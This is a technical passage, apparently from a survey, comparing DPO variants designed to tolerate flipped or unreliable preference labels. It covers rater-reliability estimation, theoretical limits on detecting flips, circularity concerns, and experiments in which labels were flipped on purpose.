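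With one hard label per pair, s is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot shift the target and DPO-PRO reduces to plain DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest that developers who want protection in this case smooth the labels first. With s = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the target becomes 0.995 when the model contradicts the label and 0.805 when it agrees. The margin then stops growing at 1.4, earlier than cDPO's 2.2. But a pair at h = −4 gets a weight of 0.98, the same as under DPO, because the adversary raises the target toward the label when the model contradicts it. DPO-PRO with smoothed labels therefore protects against overconfidence on pairs where the model agrees with the label, but not against a label that contradicts a well-founded score.

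## Losses that let the error rate vary by pair or rater

A constant flip rate implies that raters record the wrong preference as often when comparing two one-line greetings as when comparing two long legal arguments, and that careless raters make errors as often as careful ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call this assumption ungrounded. They expect more errors on long responses, which take more effort to read, and on text to which a language model assigns low probability, which people tend to find hard to follow.

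If each pair has its own flip rate εᵢ, the exact likelihood of the label on pair i becomes

P(label i) = (1 − εᵢ)q + εᵢ(1 − q)

with q = σ(h) as before. The subscript creates a new difficulty. With one label per pair, there are now as many unknown flip rates as labels. Setting ε to 1 on every contradicted pair and to 0 on every other pair gives the best fit whatever the scores are, so no label could ever count against the model.

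Collecting many similar pairs is not enough to determine the flip rate. Suppose 68% of the labels in such a group favour A. Possibly 68% of raters prefer A and no labels are flipped, or 80% prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, or 95% prefer A and 30% are flipped. All three cases predict the same data, so any method that estimates varying flip rates needs a further assumption about where the errors fall.

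### A reliability for each rater

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for cases where several observers judge the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the right answers from the observers' labels, giving reliable observers more weight, then re-estimates each observer's reliability from how well their labels match those answers, and repeats. Suppose one observer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first picks A, the other two pick B, and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or four to one in favour of A, even though a majority vote would pick B.

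Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and others introduced in 2013, extended the idea to paired comparisons. It replaces the list of right answers with Bradley-Terry scores and estimates them together with each rater's reliability. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, has the same structure, but its scores come from a language model. Dawid and Skene assessed each observer against other observers of the same item, whereas RE-PO uses the model's margins, so it can run on one label per pair.

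A rater's reliability η is 1 minus that rater's flip rate. RE-PO's first step finds the probability w that each label is correct. This is the r of the exact likelihood, with the rater's own flip rate in place of a constant:

w = ηq / [ηq + (1 − η)(1 − q)]

The second step trains the model on both possible labels, weighted by w and 1 − w, by minimising −w log σ(h) − (1 − w) log σ(−h). It also resets each rater's reliability to the average of w over their labels.

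Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 labels a pair, and the model's margin for the label is −3, which gives the labeled preference a probability of 0.047. Either the rater held that preference and reported it correctly, with probability 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043, or the rater held the opposite preference and mislabeled the pair by mistake, with probability 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095. The probability that the label is correct is therefore 0.043/(0.043 + 0.095), or about 0.31.

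As with the exact likelihood, the gradient weight is the difference w − q, which is 0.26 here, compared with 0.95 under DPO. Cao and colleagues write that when w is close to zero, the update reverses and moves the model towards the true preference. That doesn't happen if the rater is right more than half the time and w is up to date, because w is then always larger than q, so the update still moves the model towards the label, only weakly.

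The same contradictory label gets more weight when it comes from a more reliable rater. If the rater's reliability were 0.99, the label would have an 83% chance of being correct and a weight of 0.78. With a reliability of 0.6, the chance would be 7% and the weight 0.02.

In practice RE-PO updates reliabilities after every batch, moving each one a tenth of the way towards the average w of that rater's labels in the batch. If the pair at −3 were a rater's only label in its batch, their reliability would drop from 0.90 to 0.84. A label on an exact tie leaves reliability unchanged, because w equals η when q is one half. A rater who receives only close pairs therefore keeps roughly the reliability the developer started with.

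Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose probabilities already match honest preferences, which training is supposed to find.

The main RE-PO experiments used datasets that do not record who labelled what, so they treated all the labels as if one rater had given them. In that case, RE-PO reduces to a constant flip rate, estimated during training instead of fixed in advance. The MultiPref dataset identifies its 227 raters, so RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each. Most were close to 1, with a tail of lower values. Since all raters share one set of scores, a rater with low reliability may be careless or may sincerely want something different from the others.

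Some individual cases are easier to judge. One prompt asked only for a number from 1 to 14 identifying the topic of a text. Both responses began with the right number. The rejected one then added a sentence of explanation, while the one labelled better invented a series of further problems and answered several wrongly. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct.

### Predicting flips from the pair

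In FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), Xu and colleagues let the flip rate depend on the pair's features. They attribute flips to something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering. A logistic regression predicts the probability of a flip from six features: the average and the difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and DPO scores.

The loss is the exact likelihood with this predicted ε in place of a constant, and its gradient weight is

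[(1 − 2ε)q / ((1 − 2ε)q + ε)] · (1 − q)

When a pair's flip probability ε is 0.5, its weight is zero and FA-DPO ignores it. Above 0.5, the weight is negative and training moves towards the opposite label, even if the model agrees with the recorded label. For example, at a margin of 1 and ε = 0.8, the loss pushes the margin down with a weight of 0.33. RE-PO could train towards the opposite label only for a rater who is wrong more often than right.

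All six features stay the same if the two responses swap places, because the differences are absolute. FA-DPO can therefore model a higher error rate when one response is much longer, but not a tendency for raters to wrongly prefer the longer one.

In the earlier example of raters who favour GPT-4, 45% of raters honestly preferred GPT-4's response, but 67% of the labels favoured it. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the share of labels favouring GPT-4 must lie between 45% and 55%, whatever the flip rate. Letting ε vary between pairs or between raters doesn't change this range, so neither FA-DPO nor RE-PO can represent a strong one-sided bias. The bias would have to show up in their scores as a difference in quality.

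The mixture model of Afzali and colleagues can represent a bias toward GPT-4's answers. Say honest preferences favor GPT-4 45% of the time. If 60% of labels follow those preferences and 40% follow the rule "GPT-4 always wins", GPT-4's expected share of wins is 0.6 × 45% + 40% = 67%. But their method needs a separate dataset for each bias, with labels that mix only the target preference and that bias. They consider this unavoidable, since nobody can correct for a particular bias without examples of it.

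One method first trains the model on extra datasets with a trigger phrase in the prompt, so that it learns to show a bias when the phrase is present. During the main training, the method adds the model's margin with the trigger to its margin without it. A label that agrees with the bias then has a large total margin and gets little weight, while a label that goes against the bias gets more. A redescending loss does the reverse once the model has learned the bias, giving less weight to labels that go against it.

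### Routing each pair by its margin

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility. Besides being clean or flipped, a pair can be a tie, meaning that its label gives no useful direction. PLC stands for posterior label correction. The method keeps running estimates of the mean and spread of the margins, and standardises each margin by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread. It then scores the three states:

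clean: log π_clean + z/τ

flip: log π_flip − z/τ

tie: log π_tie − |z|/τ′

Here z is the standardised margin, the π terms are starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how quickly the evidence counts. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total gives three shares that add up to 1, which are used to weight three losses. The clean loss is DPO's, the flip loss is DPO's with the label reversed, and the tie loss, log(1 + e^|h|), pulls the margin back to zero. Cho and colleagues describe the shares as routing weights, not calibrated probabilities that a label is wrong.

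Subtracting the mean can give a pair a high flip share even when the model agrees with its label. As training raises the average margin, a pair can have a positive margin and still fall below average. Suppose the mean is 2 and the spread is 1. With equal starting weights and τ = τ′ = 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.5 and gets a flip share of 91%.

The tie state's score is highest at z = 0, where equal starting weights give each state a one-third share. On MultiPref, the tie state did little to separate ambiguous pairs from clear ones. Its average share was 10.0% for pairs that most raters called a tie, compared with 8.1% for pairs on which raters were unanimous.

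PLC-DPO starts as plain DPO and phases in the mixed loss up to a cap. The mixed loss also gets more weight when one of the three states dominates, and none when their shares are equal. On a contradicted pair with h = −3, the model already favours the opposite response, so DPO pulls towards the label with a weight of 0.95, while the reversed loss pulls away from it with a weight of only 0.05. Keeping even 6% of the DPO loss in the blend is enough to outweigh the reversal.

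### A weight for each pair

Luo and colleagues give every pair its own reliability w in their method, RW-DPO. They write the probability of the label as

P(label) = ½ + (w − ½)m, where m = tanh(h/2)

The agreement m ranges from −1, when the model's prediction fully contradicts the label, to 1, when it fully matches the label. At w = 1 the formula gives σ(h), as in DPO. At w = ½ the probability is one half for any margin, so the pair has no effect on training. At w = 0 the formula reverses the label.

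Without a penalty, w would go to 0 on every pair that the model contradicts. A penalty on −log w prevents this by being zero when w is 1 and growing as w falls. The penalty is steep at first, so a pair that the model agrees with or only mildly contradicts keeps a weight of exactly 1. Its slope then declines to zero, and lowering w below a saturation weight that the developer chooses adds no further penalty. The penalty for a complete reversal is therefore finite, and strong enough evidence can justify the reversal.

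RW-DPO computes m from the margin divided by a robust measure of spread. Margins grow as a model trains, so without this step a fixed penalty would flag an ever larger share of the data. Luo and colleagues do not subtract the mean, so a negative value still means that the model contradicts the label. The developer sets a cut c, in units of spread, and a pair loses weight only if its margin is below −c. With λ = e^c − 1, the first update for a contradicted pair is

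w = [λ/(1 + λ)] · (1 + |m|)/(2|m|), or 1 if this is larger

The main language-model runs used c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005. If the spread is 1, a pair at h = −3 gets a weight of 0.60 on the first pass and settles at 0.57 if its margin stays the same. RW-DPO gives the same pair almost no weight. One setting used in simulations to recover flipped labels, c = 1 with a saturation weight of 0.3, lowers the pair's weight on each pass until it reaches 0 on the seventh.

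The table compares the methods on a pair with a margin of −3. It assumes that the margins have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and that PLC-DPO uses equal starting weights, τ = τ′ = 1 and a cap of 0.95.

| Method | Estimate for this label | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.95 |
| RE-PO, rater reliability 0.9 | 31% likely to be correct | 0.26 |
| FA-DPO | Flip probability 0.5 | 0 |
| FA-DPO | Flip probability 0.8 | 0.04, downwards |
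| PLC-DPO | Flip share 99.5% | 0.01 |
| RW-DPO, language-model setting | w = 0.57 | 0.02 |
| RW-DPO, flip-recovery setting | w = 0 | 0.05, downwards |

Most of the effect here comes from removing DPO's upward weight of 0.95. Reversing the label adds little, because every reversed weight is tiny.

### How much one label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any of these methods can achieve. Suppose the true scores are known, so that nothing remains to be learned about the responses, and let d be the true gap between them. A label is either an honest Bradley-Terry judgment or the reverse of one, with equal chances beforehand. From that single label, the best possible rule misjudges whether a flip occurred with probability

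1/(1 + e^|d|)

The best rule for identifying flipped labels treats a label as honest if it favours the higher-scoring response and flipped otherwise. The rule is wrong exactly when the rater's honest preference goes against the scores, so its error rate is the probability of such a preference.

| True gap d | Chance of misjudging a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
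| 5 | 0.7% |

For near-ties the rule is close to a coin toss. Catching every flip in a dataset is harder still, because the rule must be right on every pair. Luo and colleagues show that this is possible if the gaps are slightly larger than the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. At a gap of 10, raters honestly dissent about once in 22,000 judgments. If a fixed share of the pairs has gaps below a fixed bound, the chance of identifying every flip correctly goes to zero as the dataset grows.

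Real flip rates are well below one half, which lowers the overall error but doesn't make flips easier to find. At a flip rate of 10%, the gap must exceed 2.2 before a contradicted label is more likely to be flipped than correct, as under the exact likelihood. On closer pairs, the most accurate rule is to flag nothing, which is right 90% of the time but misses every flip. At a gap of 3, flagging contradicted labels improves accuracy, but 31% of the flagged labels would be correct. This matches the 31% in the RE-PO example, so better scores could not have reduced the doubt about that label.

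A single label therefore cannot show whether a pair is ambiguous or its rater made a mistake. Luo and colleagues point out that undetected flips on close pairs make raters seem noisier than they are. Labels on clear pairs show which features people prefer, but they would be nearly unanimous however strong the preference was, so only close pairs can show its strength. A method can thus recover the right ranking and still misstate the size of majorities, as do the losses that ignore constant flips.

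Their theorems about recovering flips assume that each label is either fully reliable or fully reversed. If reliability can take values in between, a single label is one draw from an unknown probability, so no method can estimate each pair's reliability without repeated labels or further structure, such as a rater's record on other pairs.

### Circularity

All four methods use the model's margins to determine which labels to discount, but the model learned those margins from the same labels. An early mistake in the model's margins could therefore lead a method to discount the labels that would have corrected it.

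Without its penalty, RW-DPO would fit the data equally well if the model reversed its ranking of every pair and each label's weight changed from w to 1 − w. The penalty rules this out because it increases with each reversed label, which favours the solution that reverses fewer labels. RE-PO's likelihood has the same symmetry but no penalty, so RE-PO depends on a high initial reliability, set to 0.9 in the main experiments.

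A partial inversion is more realistic. Luo and colleagues describe flips that affect only a minority of pairs but always point towards the same wrong preference. Suppose accuracy and length favour the same response in 80% of pairs, and raters choose the longer response whenever the two conflict. A fifth of the labels are then wrong, yet length predicts every label. A model that has learned to reward length agrees with all of them, so RW-DPO corrects nothing.

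The main safeguard against self-confirmation is to delay correction until the model has learned something. RW-DPO starts from a completed DPO fit. FA-DPO trains its flip predictor in a warm-up phase before it begins alternating between the predictor and the language model. In Xu and colleagues' test with a fifth of the labels flipped, leaving out the warm-up lowered accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%. Cao and colleagues started RE-PO from models already trained to follow instructions. They saw no sign of self-confirmation, but accept that RE-PO might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

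Cho and colleagues address the objection most directly. They block gradients through the routing shares so that the model cannot lower its loss by relabelling a pair within the same update, though relabelling can still build up over many updates. They report that the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of all correction, and that a longer warm-up barely changed how well the method detected flips.

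Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO's flip shares against a separate reward model on 8,000 unaltered pairs. The reward model disagreed with the labels on 23% of the pairs. A randomly chosen pair from this group had a higher flip share than a randomly chosen pair from the rest 78% of the time. This is evidence that the method doesn't merely confirm its own errors, but a reward model trained on human preferences may share the raters' biases. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margins can mislead if the model and its reference make the same systematic errors.

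Flipping labels at random is a lenient test for circularity, because correct labels remain the majority among every kind of pair. Even in such a test, when Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels for a small language model, PLC-DPO placed 30% of its correction on the flipped pairs, no better than chance, while RW-DPO placed 51% on them.

Luo and colleagues' guarantees also require an initial fit that already points in nearly the right direction. Given such a fit, they prove that for a linear model whose true margins grow with the dataset, RW-DPO keeps the right direction and finds the clear flips, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. They expect plain DPO to provide this fit when flips are random and the features are symmetrically distributed, but not when flips depend on the features. The theorems do not cover the settings they used for language models. Xu and colleagues prove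 that FA-DPO learns the right preferences if its flip probabilities are correct, and the right flip probabilities if its preferences are correct. Neither result shows that it can learn both together from scratch.

### Evidence from other raters

With several labels per pair, a developer can estimate reliability without using the model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use Dawid and Skene's approach in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. For each rater, they estimate a three-by-three table of the probabilities that the rater records A, B or a tie when the true answer is A, B or a tie. Unlike a single reliability number, the table can distinguish a rater who often picks the wrong response from one who calls everything a tie.

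Their method then drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie and weights the rest by how strongly the reliable raters agree. It measures agreement as 1 minus the entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty) of the weighted vote. Among five equally reliable raters, agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.03 for a vote of three to two. The method rescales these values before training so that every remaining pair, including one with a nearly even split, gets at least half of full weight.

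This removes the circularity between the model and its labels, but each rater's estimated reliability now depends on agreement with the other raters. If four out of five raters share a preference for long answers, their agreement makes them look reliable. The fifth rater, who judges by content, looks unreliable on every pair where length and quality conflict.

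## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Nobody knows which labels in an ordinary preference dataset are wrong, so researchers add errors of their own. They swap the preferred and rejected responses in a known share of pairs, train a model with each loss, and compare the results with those from the unaltered data. They can also check whether the pairs a method corrects are the ones they swapped.

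Most of these experiments report preference accuracy, win rate, or both. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model's margin agrees with the original label. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually a language model or a reward model, rates the trained model's answer above an opponent's. A win rate of 50% means the two are tied. The two measurements can move in opposite directions, which matters when assessing what a robust loss has achieved.

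### An image test

Nishimori and colleagues first tested their symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher true score. They drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some at random, and trained a small image network on 10,000 pairs for 100 full passes over the data. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new pairs on which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs.

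| Flip rate | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |

The theoretical guarantee for flexible models requires enough labels to reveal the majority preference for each pair, and ten thousand are too few. The network saw each label a hundred times, so it probably memorized the flipped ones individually. When the network's ranking of a pair contradicts the label, the logistic loss keeps adjusting the network until it fits the label, whereas the ramp loss gives no gradient once the margin falls below −1.

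The ramp loss also did best with no flipped labels. Bradley-Terry labels include some genuine disagreement even without flips, and when the test is which digit is larger, a dissenting label is as unhelpful as a flipped one. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but it never reduces a pair's weight. It lost only 16 points between 0% and 40% flips, compared with 31 for the logistic loss, but it started 12 points lower.

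### Random flips in language models

The effects are much smaller in the language-model test by Nishimori and colleagues. They trained one Llama model with 3 billion parameters for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and another on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI ratings. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare each model's answers with reference responses. They gave rDPO the true flip rate and used ROPO's loss without its filtering steps.

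| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flips | HH-RLHF, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

DPO lost about five points on each dataset, and knowing the flip rate did not help rDPO. The sigmoid loss beat DPO throughout, but on UltraFeedback its lead was already 3.0 points with no flips and grew to 5.2 points at 40%, so more than half of its final lead has no clear connection to the flips. The ten random seeds behind each figure vary only the generated answers, so they do not measure how much a second training run would differ.

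In October 2026, Luo and colleagues found far more harm. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three seeds per setting. They used a reward model to compare its answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO for equally long on the unflipped labels. They gave both cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

| Loss | Win rate, 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | Preference accuracy at 30% |
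|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

DPO-PRO, the worst-case method of Kim, Verma and colleagues, would match DPO in a test like this, because it reduces to DPO when each pair has a single hard label.

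DPO's decline looks mostly like undertraining. Every pair starts at a margin of zero, where a flipped label produces a gradient equal in size to a clean label's but opposite in direction. A flip rate of ε therefore reduces the average gradient to 1 − 2ε times its clean value, or 80%, 60% and 40% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Two epochs then provide about as much signal as 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 epochs of clean labels. On clean labels, DPO scored 37.8 after one epoch and 50.0 after two, and a straight line through those scores predicts 45, 40 and 35. The measured scores were 45.9, 41.7 and 34.5. This crude calculation ignores the learning-rate schedule and the growth of the margins. But DPO's preference accuracy fell only from 66.7% without flips to 65.3% at 30%, which also suggests that the flips slowed learning without teaching the model a wrong ranking.

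The other two losses follow the same pattern. cDPO, which holds the margin down, scored below DPO, and rDPO, which pushes it up, scored above DPO. cDPO also had the highest accuracy in the table at ranking held-out pairs but the lowest win rate, so accurate ranking did not lead to good answers.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested Hölder-DPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to give each continuation its true score. They first discarded pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, then flipped the labels on up to 40% of the rest. Hölder-DPO scored higher on average than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. They also compared settings at 40% flips, including γ = 1, where the training loss is exactly the Brier score.

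| γ | Average sentiment score | Estimated flip rate | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Brier) | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

The last column follows from the two before it. The Brier score did worst, which makes sense if the fast-redescending losses at higher γ ignore more of the flips. At the default γ = 2, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%.

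In a larger test on multilingual dialogues, also with 40% flips, Hölder-DPO beat DPO by 63.1% to 58.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 64.7% to 60.2% with a 12-billion-parameter one. Dr. DPO came between them, at 60.6% and 62.0%, and rDPO scored slightly below DPO. This order matches the gradient weights, since Dr. DPO also gives less weight to contradicted pairs. The test reports no results at 0% flips, so it doesn't show how much of the lead depends on the flips.

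### Where the corrections land

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are both designed to find flipped pairs and correct them. Luo and colleagues used their record of the flips to check whether the methods do this. They defined the correction on a pair as the weight the method moves from the recorded label to its opposite, and measured the share of the total correction that fell on flipped pairs. If a method spread its correction at random, this share would equal the flip rate.

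| Flip rate | PLC-DPO's correction on flipped pairs | RW-DPO's correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |

PLC-DPO did no better than chance at directing its correction to the flipped labels, and its total correction was two to four times as large as RW-DPO's. Yet the two methods had almost the same average win rate across the three flip rates, 54.0 and 54.1. If win rate depended on finding the flipped labels, RW-DPO should have had a much higher one.

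The comparison isn't quite even, because RW-DPO's weights are the ones used during the second epoch, while Luo and colleagues had to recompute PLC-DPO's routing from the final model, since its code doesn't store it. By then the model may have learned some flipped labels, so its predictions no longer contradicted them. In a separate test with 20% flips, Cho and colleagues averaged the routing over the whole run. A randomly chosen flipped pair then had a higher flip share than a randomly chosen untouched pair 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

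Results were much worse on what the paper calls hard pairs. When 5% of the labels were flipped, concentrated on hard pairs, the flipped pair had the higher share only 29% of the time. This rose to 37%, 49% and 59% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A figure below 50% means PLC-DPO treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the untouched ones. One possible explanation is that a pair is hard because the model prefers the response its original label rejects, so the flipped label matches the model's preference. Even with 5% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO rated "flipped" as the most likely state for 26% of all pairs.

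### Better labels or faster training?

Luo and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much RW-DPO gains from removing bad labels. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO reduced the weight of 30% of the flipped pairs and 13% of the others. If it had deleted every pair it down-weighted, about 26% of the remaining labels would still have been flipped. DPO scored 41.7 at 20% flips and 34.5 at 30%, so it should score about 38 at 26%. By this estimate, cleaner labels account for only about 3 of the 21 points by which RW-DPO beat DPO at 30% flips.

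The one-epoch results suggest where the rest came from. Against the same two-epoch opponent, DPO scored 37.8 after one epoch, PLC-DPO 48.5 and RW-DPO 48.8. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO got nearly as far in one epoch as DPO did in two, although no labels had been flipped for them to correct. Pairs whose labels contradict the model slow the growth of the margins, so discounting or reversing them lets the model move faster in the direction it is already going. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the margins larger.

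If this is right, RW-DPO's lead over DPO should depend mainly on how far DPO has progressed, regardless of the flip rate. RW-DPO led by 5 points at 0.4 epochs of clean signal, by 10 to 21 points between 0.6 and 1.2, by 8 points at 1.6 and by 3 points at 2. These results fit the explanation only loosely, partly because RW-DPO used a different cut in the one-epoch runs, but the lead is largest in the middle, as expected if RW-DPO mostly made the same progress sooner.

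Preference accuracy also suggests that these methods don't recover the true preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, they ranked unflipped held-out pairs about 4 points less accurately than DPO, although better labels should have made them more accurate. An ablation by Cho and colleagues on unflipped UltraFeedback labels gives similar evidence. PLC-DPO averaged 59.0% against DPO over four sets of prompts, but 51.6% without its reversed-label loss. Either UltraFeedback already contains many reversed labels, or training against contradicted labels helps for reasons unrelated to rater error.

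Ordinary regularisation doesn't explain the gains either, because cDPO restrains the margins most directly and has the lowest win rates in the test. "Sharpening" seems a better word for what PLC-DPO and RW-DPO do. Luo and colleagues stopped every method at two epochs, so a direct test would be to train DPO on the flipped labels for longer, or at a higher learning rate, and see whether it catches up.

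### Flips that follow a pattern

Random flips are equally likely on close and clear pairs and don't depend on any feature of the responses. Luo and colleagues compared them in simulations with flips concentrated on pairs with a high value of an irrelevant feature, and with flips only on clear pairs, which have a true gap of at least 3.5. The score in these simulations is a weighted sum of features, and the true weights are known. The table gives the average angle, in degrees, between the learned and true weights for each kind of flip. The angle is zero when the model ranks every pair correctly. Flip rates ranged from 10% to 40% for random and feature-based flips and were 5% or 10% for flips on clear pairs.

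| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature | Flips on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 8.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.6 |
| rDPO | 21.9 | 33.9 | 8.4 |
| Exact likelihood | 21.4 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 21.6 | 33.1 | 6.4 |
| RW-DPO | 21.7 | 32.4 | 5.3 |

Under random flips, no robust loss improves the ranking by more than about half a degree, but most of them make the size of the margins more accurate. The average error in the weights, relative to their true size, falls from 63% under DPO to 38% under RW-DPO.

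Modelling the noise helps mainly when the flips are on clear pairs. RW-DPO and the exact likelihood remove about four fifths of the extra error that these flips cause. rDPO, which assumes the same constant flip rate as the exact likelihood but doesn't discount contradicted labels, removes almost none. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO flagged 99%, but only 35% of its flags were correct. When Luo and colleagues lowered the threshold for a clear pair to a gap of 1.5, the share of flips that RW-DPO flagged fell to 70%.

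Golden HH is a version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 rewrote the preferred responses, so one response is clearly better in nearly every pair. Fujisawa and colleagues flipped up to 40% of its labels at random, and Hölder-DPO identified the flipped labels almost perfectly. In Luo and colleagues' language-model test on UltraFeedback, RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels.

A flip on a near-tie, by contrast, is almost impossible to detect, but it should also do little damage, because the two responses are about equally good to learn from. Cho and colleagues came closest to testing this when they replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with equally rated pairs labelled at random. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 points to 18.5. RE-PO, which has no tie state, went from 3.2 points behind DPO to 1.6 ahead.

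The tie state may not have produced PLC-DPO's gain. When Cho and colleagues scored the 30% set with a model trained on the original data, the average tie share was 9.4% on the injected ties and 8.4% on the other pairs. The flip share differed more, at 19.4% on the injected ties and 12.7% on the others, so PLC-DPO gave more weight to reversing the injected ties' labels than to ignoring them.

Flips that depend on the features of a pair do the most harm. Xu and colleagues built a random rule from features such as length and flipped every pair for which the rule gave a probability above 0.8, adjusting the rule to reach the flip rate they wanted. This made every label above the threshold wrong and left the rest unchanged. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Golden HH and compared it with its starting version.

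| Loss | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 10% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 10% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 34.1 | 26.9 |
| cDPO | 99.2 | 93.2 | 60.9 | 88.4 | 57.0 | 49.1 |
| rDPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 82.8 | 54.1 |
| ROPO | 98.8 | 93.3 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 81.2 | 49.2 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 78.6 |

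DPO's accuracy on unflipped test pairs was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Each figure is within 4 points of 100% minus the flip rate, the score expected of a model that had learned the true preference on one side of the boundary and its reverse on the other. The constant-rate losses did about the same at 40%. They rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar pairs, and every label beyond the boundary was wrong.

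FA-DPO's performance barely dropped, but the test suits it unusually well. Its flip predictor is a logistic regression on features of the pair, and so was the rule that created the flips. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving the predictor only the length features, but the test still doesn't show how FA-DPO would handle errors that depend on something it doesn't measure, such as whether a rater knows the subject.

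### What robust losses cost without flips

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate may correct for errors that aren't there, which can make the learned weights less accurate. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flips, the relative error in the weights was 0.16 for DPO, 0.18 for RW-DPO, 0.24 for cDPO, 0.25 for PLC-DPO, 0.31 for the exact likelihood and 0.45 for rDPO. The exact likelihood and rDPO had the largest errors because they assume a positive flip rate and inflate the margins to undo flips that never happened.

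Language-model results depend heavily on the dataset. On unflipped Golden HH, in the table above, ROPO's win rate was 16.5 points below DPO's and rDPO's was 9.7 below. On unflipped UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues found all five losses within 1.4 points of each other. The worst result in any of these tests was ROPO's when Cho and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Nectar dataset. ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with DPO on the unflipped labels, but 69.3% when both had trained on data with 30% flips. With unflipped labels, the sigmoid loss, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not lower win rates in the main language-model comparisons above and usually raised them by a few points, as one would expect if part of their benefit is unrelated to noise.

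### Why measured harm varies so much

DPO lost 5 points when 40% of labels were flipped in one test, and 53 points when 10% were flipped in another. Win rates against different opponents are easier to compare as log-odds because, under the Bradley-Terry model, changing the opponent shifts every log-odds figure by the same amount, so the drop between two figures stays the same.

| Dataset and training | Flips | DPO's win rate | Fall in log-odds |
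|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Llama 3B, one epoch | 40%, random | 60.3 → 55.5 | 0.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3B, one epoch | 40%, random | 84.5 → 79.6 | 0.3 |
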